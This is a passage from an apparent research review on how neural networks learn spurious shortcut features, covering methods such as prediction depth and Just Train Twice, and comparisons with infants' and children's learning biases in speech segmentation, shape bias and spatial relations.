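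Fazla and Hashemi score each example by each network's average loss on it during training. They use this average as a substitute for measuring how much a network has to memorise the example, which takes more compute. They first select examples that were hard for the biased network, which are likely to be minority examples, and then use the other network's scores to fill the remaining places.

Training on the 10% of Waterbirds selected in this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on the whole dataset with balanced classes. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Ten per cent of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so the 240 minority images could make up half of the subset. A random 10% with equal numbers from each group gave a slightly higher worst-group accuracy (92.7%), but choosing it requires group labels.

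Selecting the examples with the highest EL2N, an error-based score, also worked fairly well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%. On MetaShift, another photograph dataset, it reached only 35.2%, while Fazla and Hashemi's method reached 79.4%. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a selection method will work elsewhere.

### Prediction depth

A network's layers also hold evidence about what it is learning. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposed that a network effectively decides easy examples after only a few layers and needs more for difficult ones. The paper's measure of this is prediction depth.

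To calculate an image's prediction depth, researchers first store the activations of some training images at every layer. For the new image, they find the stored images with the most similar activations at a given layer and take the most common class among them as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the prediction no longer changes, whether or not it is correct. If the six layers of a network predict land, water, land, land, land and land, the depth is 3.

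In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They trained a network on KMNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters, after adding a white patch whose position indicated the class. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch was about 8% accurate on the original characters, compared with about 98% for one trained without it.

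The next tests used two chest X-ray datasets. One took its COVID-19 cases from one source and its negative cases from another. The other took most of its pneumonia cases from one hospital collection and most of its healthy cases from another. In both, the network settled many predictions in its first four layers, and heat maps showed that these layers responded to areas outside the lungs. Such early decisions are suspicious because people find both diagnoses difficult.

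In a third dataset, the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the label but doesn't help find untreated patients. The network's score for ranking patients above healthy people, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Many predictions settled at layers 4 and 40, and heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

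The peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after one epoch and hardly changed afterwards. In the other datasets with shortcuts, a similar peak was visible by epoch 2. Harder examples had no clear prediction at first and later settled at layer 88. Ordinary accuracy curves did not show these differences.

An early peak shows only that some feature is easy to use. Ordinary handwritten digits also have a low mean depth (2.2), even though the intended feature is the digit's shape. Someone still has to judge whether the task should be that easy and find out what the early layers detect.

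### Spurious features that do no harm

Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the task harder for the model, and benign otherwise. The same feature can be harmful to one network and benign to another, as location is in the pictures of stars and moons.

To test the distinction, they used two-part images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, with the spurious picture on top and both halves predicting the label perfectly. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and then tested it with the top half blank. The depths in the table are averages for each kind of picture on its own:

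| Spurious picture | Core picture | Accuracy with the spurious half blank |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

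When the spurious picture was harder than the core picture, the network was almost perfectly accurate without it. When the spurious picture was easier, accuracy without it fell to chance in two cases and to 68.8% in the third, where results varied widely between runs. Depth therefore predicted which picture the network relied on in all six pairs.

However, a network that passes the test with half the image blanked may still make errors when the two halves indicate different labels. "Harmless" may also be too strong when the features are close in difficulty, because Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still delayed learning.

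### When the shortcut does not come first

Just Train Twice, SPARE, Fazla and Hashemi's method, and the use of prediction depth all assume that the network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested how well Just Train Twice and SPARE identify minority groups when that assumption is less clearly true. They paused training after every epoch and compared the examples each method picked out with the true minority examples. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

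Both methods identified the minority examples well when the features were products of inputs and the spurious product was much simpler. The network learns such features one after the other, so its early errors help identify those examples.

They did badly with staircase features, where the network learns parts of the spurious and core features at the same time. The spurious feature depended on the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to 10 terms, and the core feature on a similar sum of 14 terms. The Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 throughout training, both on this task and on images that paired cats and dogs (the core feature) with trucks and cars (the spurious one). Prediction depth might also miss the truck and car shortcut, since planes and cars had the greatest mean depth in Murali and colleagues' experiments.

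Debiasing methods then made the networks worse on these datasets. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature on balanced data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the paired photographs, the correlation was 0.375 after ordinary training and at most 0.15 after debiasing. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 0.55, so the network had learned more about cats and dogs than its answers showed.

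A method can work despite a low Jaccard score. The Waterbirds list from Just Train Twice scores only about 0.31 by the counts in the earlier table, yet retraining with it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. The score measures how closely a list matches the minority groups, but the gain from retraining also depends on class balance.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the methods identified minority groups poorly in real datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments. Liu and colleagues' results on MultiNLI are consistent with this, since the list had to include about 30% of the training data to capture 67% of the worst group.

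### Several shortcuts, or a weak one

When a dataset has more than one shortcut, an early error doesn't reveal which of them caused it. Yang and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on UrbanCars, using errors from either the first or the second epoch. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when each shortcut is mismatched:

| Method | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
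| Just Train Twice, epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Waiting one more epoch changed which shortcut the method corrected. This fits the earlier finding that an ordinary network follows the background more than the object after one epoch, but both about equally after two.

SPARE did much better, but outputs can also be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues' formula adds the features' contributions, so if the background and the object contribute equally, a car with only a misleading background has the same output as one with only a misleading object. The clusters can then reveal a problem without identifying the feature responsible.

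A weaker correlation gives a weaker signal. With two equally common classes, the factor (n_cs − n_c′s)/n is 0.45 when the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, but 0.10 when it matches in 60%. The outputs of the two groups will then overlap unless the feature is large or the noise is small.

A feature with a weak early signal can still become important later. The network in Lim and colleagues' experiment with smaller birds came to rely on the background late in training, as did the network trained on Radhakrishnan and colleagues' pictures with the star. Early errors would probably not have revealed either feature.

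When the correlation is perfect, there are no minority examples to identify from errors, outputs or losses. Prediction depth can still give a warning, as it did when the white patch matched the label on every Japanese character.

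## Do the learning biases of infants predict what networks pick up?

Probes, description lengths and feature-strength ratings can only rank features that someone has already thought of. Studies of infants are another source of candidates. For about 30 years, developmental psychologists have recorded which regularities infants notice and which they follow when two conflict. If networks shared these preferences, the studies could help predict shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

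### How infants find words in fluent speech

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants must find the boundaries some other way. One clue is transitional probability, the probability that one syllable follows another:

P(Y after X) = (frequency of XY) / (frequency of X)

In "pretty baby", the second syllable of "pretty" is very likely to follow the first. "Ba" is much less likely to follow "pretty", because many other words can come next. A low transitional probability therefore suggests a word boundary.

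Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use this clue. A speech synthesiser read out four made-up words, including "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", in random order for two minutes, without pauses or changes in stress. The stream contained 180 words, about 45 of each. "Da" followed "bi" every time, so that transitional probability was 45/45 = 1. The first syllable of each of the other three words followed "ku" about 15 times, so each of those probabilities was 15/45 = 0.33.

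The infants then heard single three-syllable strings. Each string repeated until the infant looked away from a blinking light or had looked at it for 15 seconds. In one experiment, 24 infants listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average, and to strings whose syllables had never occurred in that order for 8.85 seconds. In a harder experiment, another 24 infants heard words and "part-words". A part-word joins the end of one word to the start of the next, as "bupado" does, so the infants had heard it in the stream. These infants listened to the words for 6.77 seconds on average and to the part-words for 7.60 seconds. The researchers took the longer times as a sign that the infants found those strings less familiar.

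The words might have become familiar simply because the infants heard them more often, about 45 times each compared with about 15 for each part-word, and not because of the transitional probabilities. Johnson (2020) explains that Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) addressed this in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* by testing words and part-words that had occurred equally often. This is possible if some words are more common than others. Suppose one common word occurs 90 times and is followed by another common word 45 of those times. The part-word that joins them then occurs as often as a rarer word heard 45 times, but the transitional probability at its boundary is only 45/90 = 0.5.

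The researchers concluded that infants use transitional probabilities to find words. Aslin and Saffran (2025) write in their review, *Statistical learning*, that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs.

Language models such as Pythia fit the same kind of statistic early in training. The infants' task is also closer to a language model's than to an image classifier's, because nobody gave the infants labels or told them whether they were right. But the listening times show only that infants can tell the strings apart. To find out which cue infants rely on, researchers need a test in which the cues conflict.

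### Stress against statistics

Many English words begin with a stressed syllable, as "baby" does, so stress is another clue to where a word starts. The two clues conflict in a word like "guitar". Its syllables keep occurring together, so their transitional probability is high, but the stress on "tar" suggests that a new word starts there.

Thiessen and Saffran (2003) played infants streams of speech in which stress and transitional probability marked different word boundaries. Nine-month-olds followed the stress and ignored the statistics, while seven-month-olds paid more attention to the statistics. They suggest that infants first use statistics to find some words, and learn from those words that English words tend to start with a stressed syllable. If so, the early cue helps infants learn the later one. In gradient starvation, by contrast, the feature that a network learns first slows the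 learning of other features.

The nine-month-olds' choice partly resembles a shortcut. Stress correctly marks the start of many English words but fails on exceptions such as "guitar", and in these streams the infants followed it over a cue that was correct. By 11 months, infants begin to pick out words like "guitar" from speech, but *At 11 months, prosody still outranks statistics* (Johnson and Seidl, 2009) found that they still follow stress when it conflicts with the statistics. The 11-month-olds recognised words marked only by statistics, but when the speech also contained conflicting stress, they preferred the strings that began with a stressed syllable.

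These infants listened longer to familiar strings, whereas those in the 1996 experiments listened longer to unfamiliar ones. Listening times in a conflict test are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison test that has only one cue, like the one Johnson and Seidl ran.

The switch from statistics to stress is not a general rule of development either. In *Prosody outweighs statistics in 6‐month‐old German‐learning infants' speech segmentation*, Marimon, Langus and Höhle found that stress influenced German-learning six-month-olds more than statistics did, even though these infants were younger than the seven-month-olds who followed the statistics in Thiessen and Saffran's experiment. Age alone cannot explain the difference, which could come from the language, the artificial speech or the procedure. A prediction for networks based on this research would therefore depend on which group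 of infants it used.

### Varied examples reveal distant patterns

Infants, like language models, have more trouble with patterns that span a gap. In *Variability and detection of invariant structure* (2002), Gómez tested 18-month-olds and adults on strings of three made-up words, such as "pel kicey jic". The first word determined the third, and the middle word varied.

In a simplified version of the design, one language contains the strings aXc and bXd, and the other contains aXd and bXc, where X can be any of several middle words. Both languages have the same neighbouring pairs, since a and b can each come before any X, and c and d can each come after it. A learner can therefore tell the languages apart only by noticing which third word goes with which first word.

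Gómez also varied the number of middle words, using sets of 2, 6, 12 and 24 according to *An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning* (2023). With two middle words, the transitional probability from a to a particular X is 0.5, and with 24 it is about 0.04. In the first language, the probability that c comes two places after a is 1 in both cases. Infants and adults learned the distant pattern only when the neighbouring words were least predictable. Gómez attributes this to the neighbouring pairs being too unstable to learn in that condition.

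*The Developmental Trajectory of Nonadjacent Dependency Learning* reports that 12-month-olds failed to learn these dependencies even though the middle word varied, but that 15-month-olds were beginning to track them.

The effect of varying the middle word resembles Kawata and colleagues' finding that more varied gaps led transformers to copy by content instead of position. But copying from a fixed position was a shortcut that worked throughout training, whereas learners could not use the neighbouring words in Gómez's strings to tell the two languages apart, even though those words competed for their attention.

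Aslin and Saffran report that infants tend to generalise a pattern more broadly when they hear many different examples of it than when they hear very few. The same holds for adults and children learning more complex grammar. Li and Webb found a similar effect in language models, where a larger vocabulary led the models to compare tokens instead of memorising the roles of individual ones.

Infants who fail to generalise a hard-to-learn pattern may succeed if they have already heard a related pattern in an easier setting. Pretraining might help a network in a similar way.

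### Why learners need constraints

Infants could in principle track many different statistics. The four-word language in the 1996 study had 12 syllables, which can form 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 sequences of three. Pairs separated by one syllable add another 144 possibilities, as does each longer gap. The infants heard four or five syllables per second.

Aslin and Saffran argue that infants cope because they do not search all possible statistics. What infants already know limits which regularities they consider next. They can track only syllables until they have learned some words, and then they can track sequences of words. Evolved biases and limited memory narrow the search further.

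Learning constraints seem to differ between species. Saffran (2007) reports experiments that used similar materials and methods with 12-month-old infants and adult cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey. The infants quickly learned complex grammars that had predictive patterns, in which one kind of word makes another kind likely, but failed to learn grammars without them. The tamarins used predictive patterns only in some conditions.

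Networks also have constraints, but there is no reason to assume they are the same as those of infants. A transformer can receive a whole sequence at once and process it many times during training, so the limits of an infant's memory don't apply to it. It also has constraints that infants may lack, such as gradient descent's bias toward directions with high variance. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting biases agree, and researchers have compared children with networks on objects, spatial relations and words.

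### Shape, colour and texture

Two- and three-year-olds who learn a new name for an object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape, even when these differ in size or texture. This tendency, called the shape bias, develops in toddlers and can be taught. Smith and colleagues (2002) gave 17-month-olds weekly play sessions for seven weeks, in which an adult named four kinds of object. Objects with the same name had the same shape but different colours and materials. When the children were later taught new names, they extended them to objects of the same shape, while a control group that had no sessions did not.

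The standard ImageNet networks of 2018 preferred texture to shape, the opposite of what this bias would predict, as in Geirhos and colleagues' example of the cat with an elephant's skin. However, Ritter and colleagues (2017) found that a network trained on ImageNet did have a shape bias, matching objects by shape about 68% of the time. Their test compared shape with colour and did not include texture.

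Together, the two results suggest that ImageNet networks prefer texture to shape and shape to colour. Hermann and Lampinen found the reverse order in their networks, though they measured how easily a probe could read each feature, not how the networks classify images whose features conflict. Even so, convolutional networks can't be said to have a single preference for or against shape that researchers could compare with children's.

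Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, used small networks to simulate the play sessions of Smith and colleagues. In the simplest version, each object was a list of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The network learned to name objects whose names depended only on shape. The researchers then gave it an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They took the network's choice to be whichever of the three produced internal activity most similar to the first object's.

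Before training, the network chose the shape match 35% of the time, which is close to chance. A convolutional network that received pictures of coloured polygons started at 38%. The table shows how many examples were enough to reach 70%, the threshold the researchers used for a substantial shape bias:

| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Shape match chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 3 | 80% |
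| Fully connected | 2 | 6 | 71% |
| Convolutional | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Convolutional | 32 | 3 | 74% |
| Convolutional | 4 | 12 | 70% |

The children in the study by Smith and colleagues came close to 70% with four categories and two examples of each, although they also had experience outside the sessions. Eight categories with six examples each make 48 pictures, compared with more than a million in ImageNet, so a network doesn't need an enormous dataset to acquire a shape bias.

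However, only shape predicted the name in the training data, while colour and texture varied at random, so the networks' shape bias reflects how the objects were named. When Feinman and Lake based the names on colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias from less data than the shape bias had required. This suggests that colour was easier to learn than shape, so a network trained on data in which both predicted the name would probably have relied on colour, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did.

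When the researchers drew texture directly on the objects, an untrained network already favoured shape, so they had to put texture in a separate image channel. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that shape was easier to decode than texture from an untrained network. The ImageNet networks' preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet and not from the convolutional architecture alone.

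In a study of eight children, Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) found that attention to shape increased as the children began to learn nouns faster. In Feinman and Lake's networks, too, the development of the shape bias predicted when word learning would speed up. The two processes may depend on each other or on a common cause, since every new name in the networks' vocabulary was further evidence that objects with the same name have the same shape.

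### Children and a network learning the same categories

Comparing children with ImageNet networks is difficult because the two have learned from such different images. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, therefore taught children and a network the same new categories. Twenty-four children aged five to seven saw six pairs of made-up objects per category, each pair for six seconds. Size, shape or surface pattern determined whether an object belonged to the category. The experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six of the pairs. The children then saw 12 new objects and picked out the ones that belonged. The researchers trained an 18-layer convolutional network on the same kinds of pairs, using 20 different random seeds.

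The pairs were either closely or loosely matched. In closely matched pairs, two objects from different categories differed only in the feature that mattered, and two from the same category had different colours. In loosely matched pairs, objects from different categories also differed in other ways, and objects from the same category had the same colour as well, which made it harder to tell which feature mattered. The average scores with one and six labelled pairs were:

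| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | close | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Pattern | close | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Shape | close | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Size | loose | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern | loose | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Shape | loose | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

A forecast based on the children's results would have been wrong about both size and shape. Size was the hardest feature for the children but the easiest for the network. Shape was the network's worst feature in every row of the comparison, although the children did well on it.

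A forecast based on Scimeca and colleagues' networks, which relied more on scale than on shape, would have been more accurate. Size may be easy for a network to learn because a larger object changes more pixels.

The loosely matched pairs come closest to a test of shortcuts, because two objects from the same category always shared a colour unrelated to membership. On average, loose matching lowered the children's scores by about 20 points, but the drop for shape was small enough to be due to chance. The network's score on shape stayed between 53% and 60% regardless of how many pairs had labels. The network may have grouped the objects by colour, but the researchers did not test this directly.

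The two tasks were designed to match but still differed slightly. For pairs without names, the experimenter only told the children to look, whereas the network's training signal indicated whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children's scores counted how many of the six category members they identified, while the network's accuracy covered every test image. The children also had five years of experience looking at objects. These differences make it unwise to compare the sizes of the scores, but they don't easily explain why the order of the features reversed.

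### Above, below and between

Spatial relations provide better evidence of an order that infants and networks share. Infants of three to four months can learn that a dot is always above a bar, and then look longer at a picture with the dot below it. They don't show this ability with "between" until six or seven months. They also recognise a relation between familiar objects before they recognise it when a new object replaces the dot.

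Davidson, Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks*, tested whether the relations that infants learn later are also harder for networks. The networks had been trained on photographs or video, but not on relations. Each test used three pictures. The first showed an object in some relation to a bar or a pair of bars, the second showed the same relation with the object in a new place, and the third showed a different relation. The network passed if its internal activity was more similar for the first two. The object was equally far from its original position in the second and third pictures, so distance alone could not distinguish them.

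The table compares the age at which infants succeed with the accuracy of one architecture, ResNeXt. One version had trained on ImageNet, and the other on 221 hours of video from a camera on a young child's head:

| Relation | Object | Age of infants | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on child's video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below | same | 3–4 months | 89% | 100% |
| Above or below | new | 6–7 months | 78% | 99% |
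| Between | same | 6–7 months | 66% | 92% |
| Between | new | 9–10 months | 58% | 91% |

All eight trained networks did better on "above or below" than on "between". Most also did better when the object stayed the same, although the networks trained on the child's video were sometimes so accurate that the difference almost disappeared. Untrained networks scored between 47% and 58%, where chance is 50%. The architectures alone therefore did not produce this order of difficulty, which appeared only after training on images.

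The agreement did not extend to every relation. When the researchers turned the pictures on their side, so that the relations became "left or right" and "sideways between", their first set of networks did not reproduce the infants' order. The researchers traced this to choices in how they had trained the networks. Training a network on mirrored copies of its images, for instance, makes it less likely to learn to distinguish left from right.

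The networks also did not reliably match infants on containment. Infants who have watched one object go inside another treat a new view of this as more familiar than a view of an object behind or on top of another. A linear probe could read the relation from the networks' activity with very high accuracy, so the networks did represent containment, but it didn't determine which pictures they treated as similar.

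These results show how well networks distinguish relations after training, while the infant studies show the age at which the ability appears. Davidson and colleagues don't claim that a particular accuracy corresponds to a particular age. Comparing the order in which networks and infants learn relations would require testing a network repeatedly during training.

### What a new noun means

Most of these comparisons use images, but the shape bias also affects how children learn words. A child who has noticed that balls share one shape and blocks share another can expect the next new noun to name things that share a shape too. Psychologists call this kind of generalisation about categories an overhypothesis. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small language models form overhypotheses.

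The models had 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters and were trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The three invented adjectives stood for shape, colour and texture. In the main condition, each of 32 nouns always went with the same shape word, while its colour and texture words varied. The models then chose between two shape words for a noun. They were right every time for nouns from the training set, but only 51–52% of the time for new ones.

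Cacioli concludes that the models learned individual facts without learning the general rule, but the test for new nouns could not have detected the rule. For example, the test might ask whether a "zull" is "sallo" or "mundi". Knowing that all zulls have the same shape isn't enough to tell which shape it is, so a child with a perfect shape bias would also score 50%.

A smaller, better-designed test gave the model one example sentence, which described a zull as "sallo", before the question. This improved the average rank of the right shape word from 5.65 to 4.28. But the same sentence improved the rank almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the model had become more likely to repeat the word whatever the noun was.

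Even this result may have a technical cause. The new nouns had never occurred in training, so the model had never adjusted the numbers that represent them. Its internal activity was almost identical for all of them, and replacing these numbers with those of familiar nouns removed the problem. A model that cannot tell new nouns apart cannot connect an example with the right one, whereas a child can hear the difference between "zull" and "blicket" without having learned either word.

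Another condition gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. Some nouns had a fixed shape and others a fixed texture, and the two groups appeared in different sentence patterns. On nouns with a fixed texture, the models were 98–100% correct when the question included the usual sentence pattern but only 14–24% correct when it contained just the noun. They seem to have relied on the pattern, as Shaib and colleagues' models partly did. Cacioli suspects that the uniform sentences encouraged this. He suggests that more varied ones might change the result, which would fit Kawata and colleagues' findings, but the experiments did not test that.

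### Similar data or similar learners?

Children and networks may rely on the same features either because they learned from data with the same structure or because they favour those features even when the data don't. Only in the second case could we use a study of infants to forecast which of two equally predictive features a network will follow.

Much of the agreement could come from the data. Small networks develop a shape bias like that of toddlers when names follow shape, but develop a colour bias when names follow colour. The data may also explain why varied examples help, since variety weakens some associations and leaves others intact for any learner that accumulates evidence. Saxe and colleagues used deep linear networks to model how children learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and this order also depends on how strongly each distinction shapes the data.

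The results on spatial relations are harder to classify. Untrained networks did not show the infants' order, so training on images must have contributed to it. Yet networks trained on web photographs and networks trained on a child's video both showed it. "Above or below" may be a more common or more consistent difference in any collection of images. It may also be simpler to compute, since it involves one reference object and "between" involves two, although Davidson and colleagues found similar results when they used two bars for both.

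Some of the infants' preferences also depend on their earlier experience. If Thiessen and Saffran are right, infants follow stress only after they have learned how English words sound. We would then have no reason to expect the same preference in a network trained on different speech, or on text that doesn't mark stress. Even an exact measurement of what nine-month-olds do would reflect both how they learn and what they have already heard.

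Even when both learners get the same data, small choices about the network can decide whether it matches people. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) showed this with adults in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*. Participants watched a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects, and certain objects tended to follow others. The pairs changed after every 50, so an object could predict one successor in one context and a different one in the next. Nobody told the participants about the pairs, and in one of the two experiments nothing in the pictures marked the change. They still chose the right successor more often than chance when they had just seen a few pairs from the relevant context.

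The researchers trained recurrent networks on the same amount of material and varied the size of the random starting weights. Networks with moderately varied starting weights learned the two contexts and matched the participants best. All the networks had the same data and architecture, so the close match with people depended on the starting weights.

Existing comparisons have not tested whether infants' biases predict which features networks learn. Qiu and Leong used one defining feature per category, and Davidson and colleagues tested one relation at a time, so neither measured which of two equally useful features a network would rely on. A direct test would take several pairs of features for which infants have a known preference and build a diagonal training set for each pair. Researchers would use the infants' preferences to predict which feature the networks would rely on, then run conflict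 tests with different architectures and starting weights. They would also need to compare these predictions with those from a probe on an untrained network, because infant data are useful for forecasting only if they add something to that much easier measurement.
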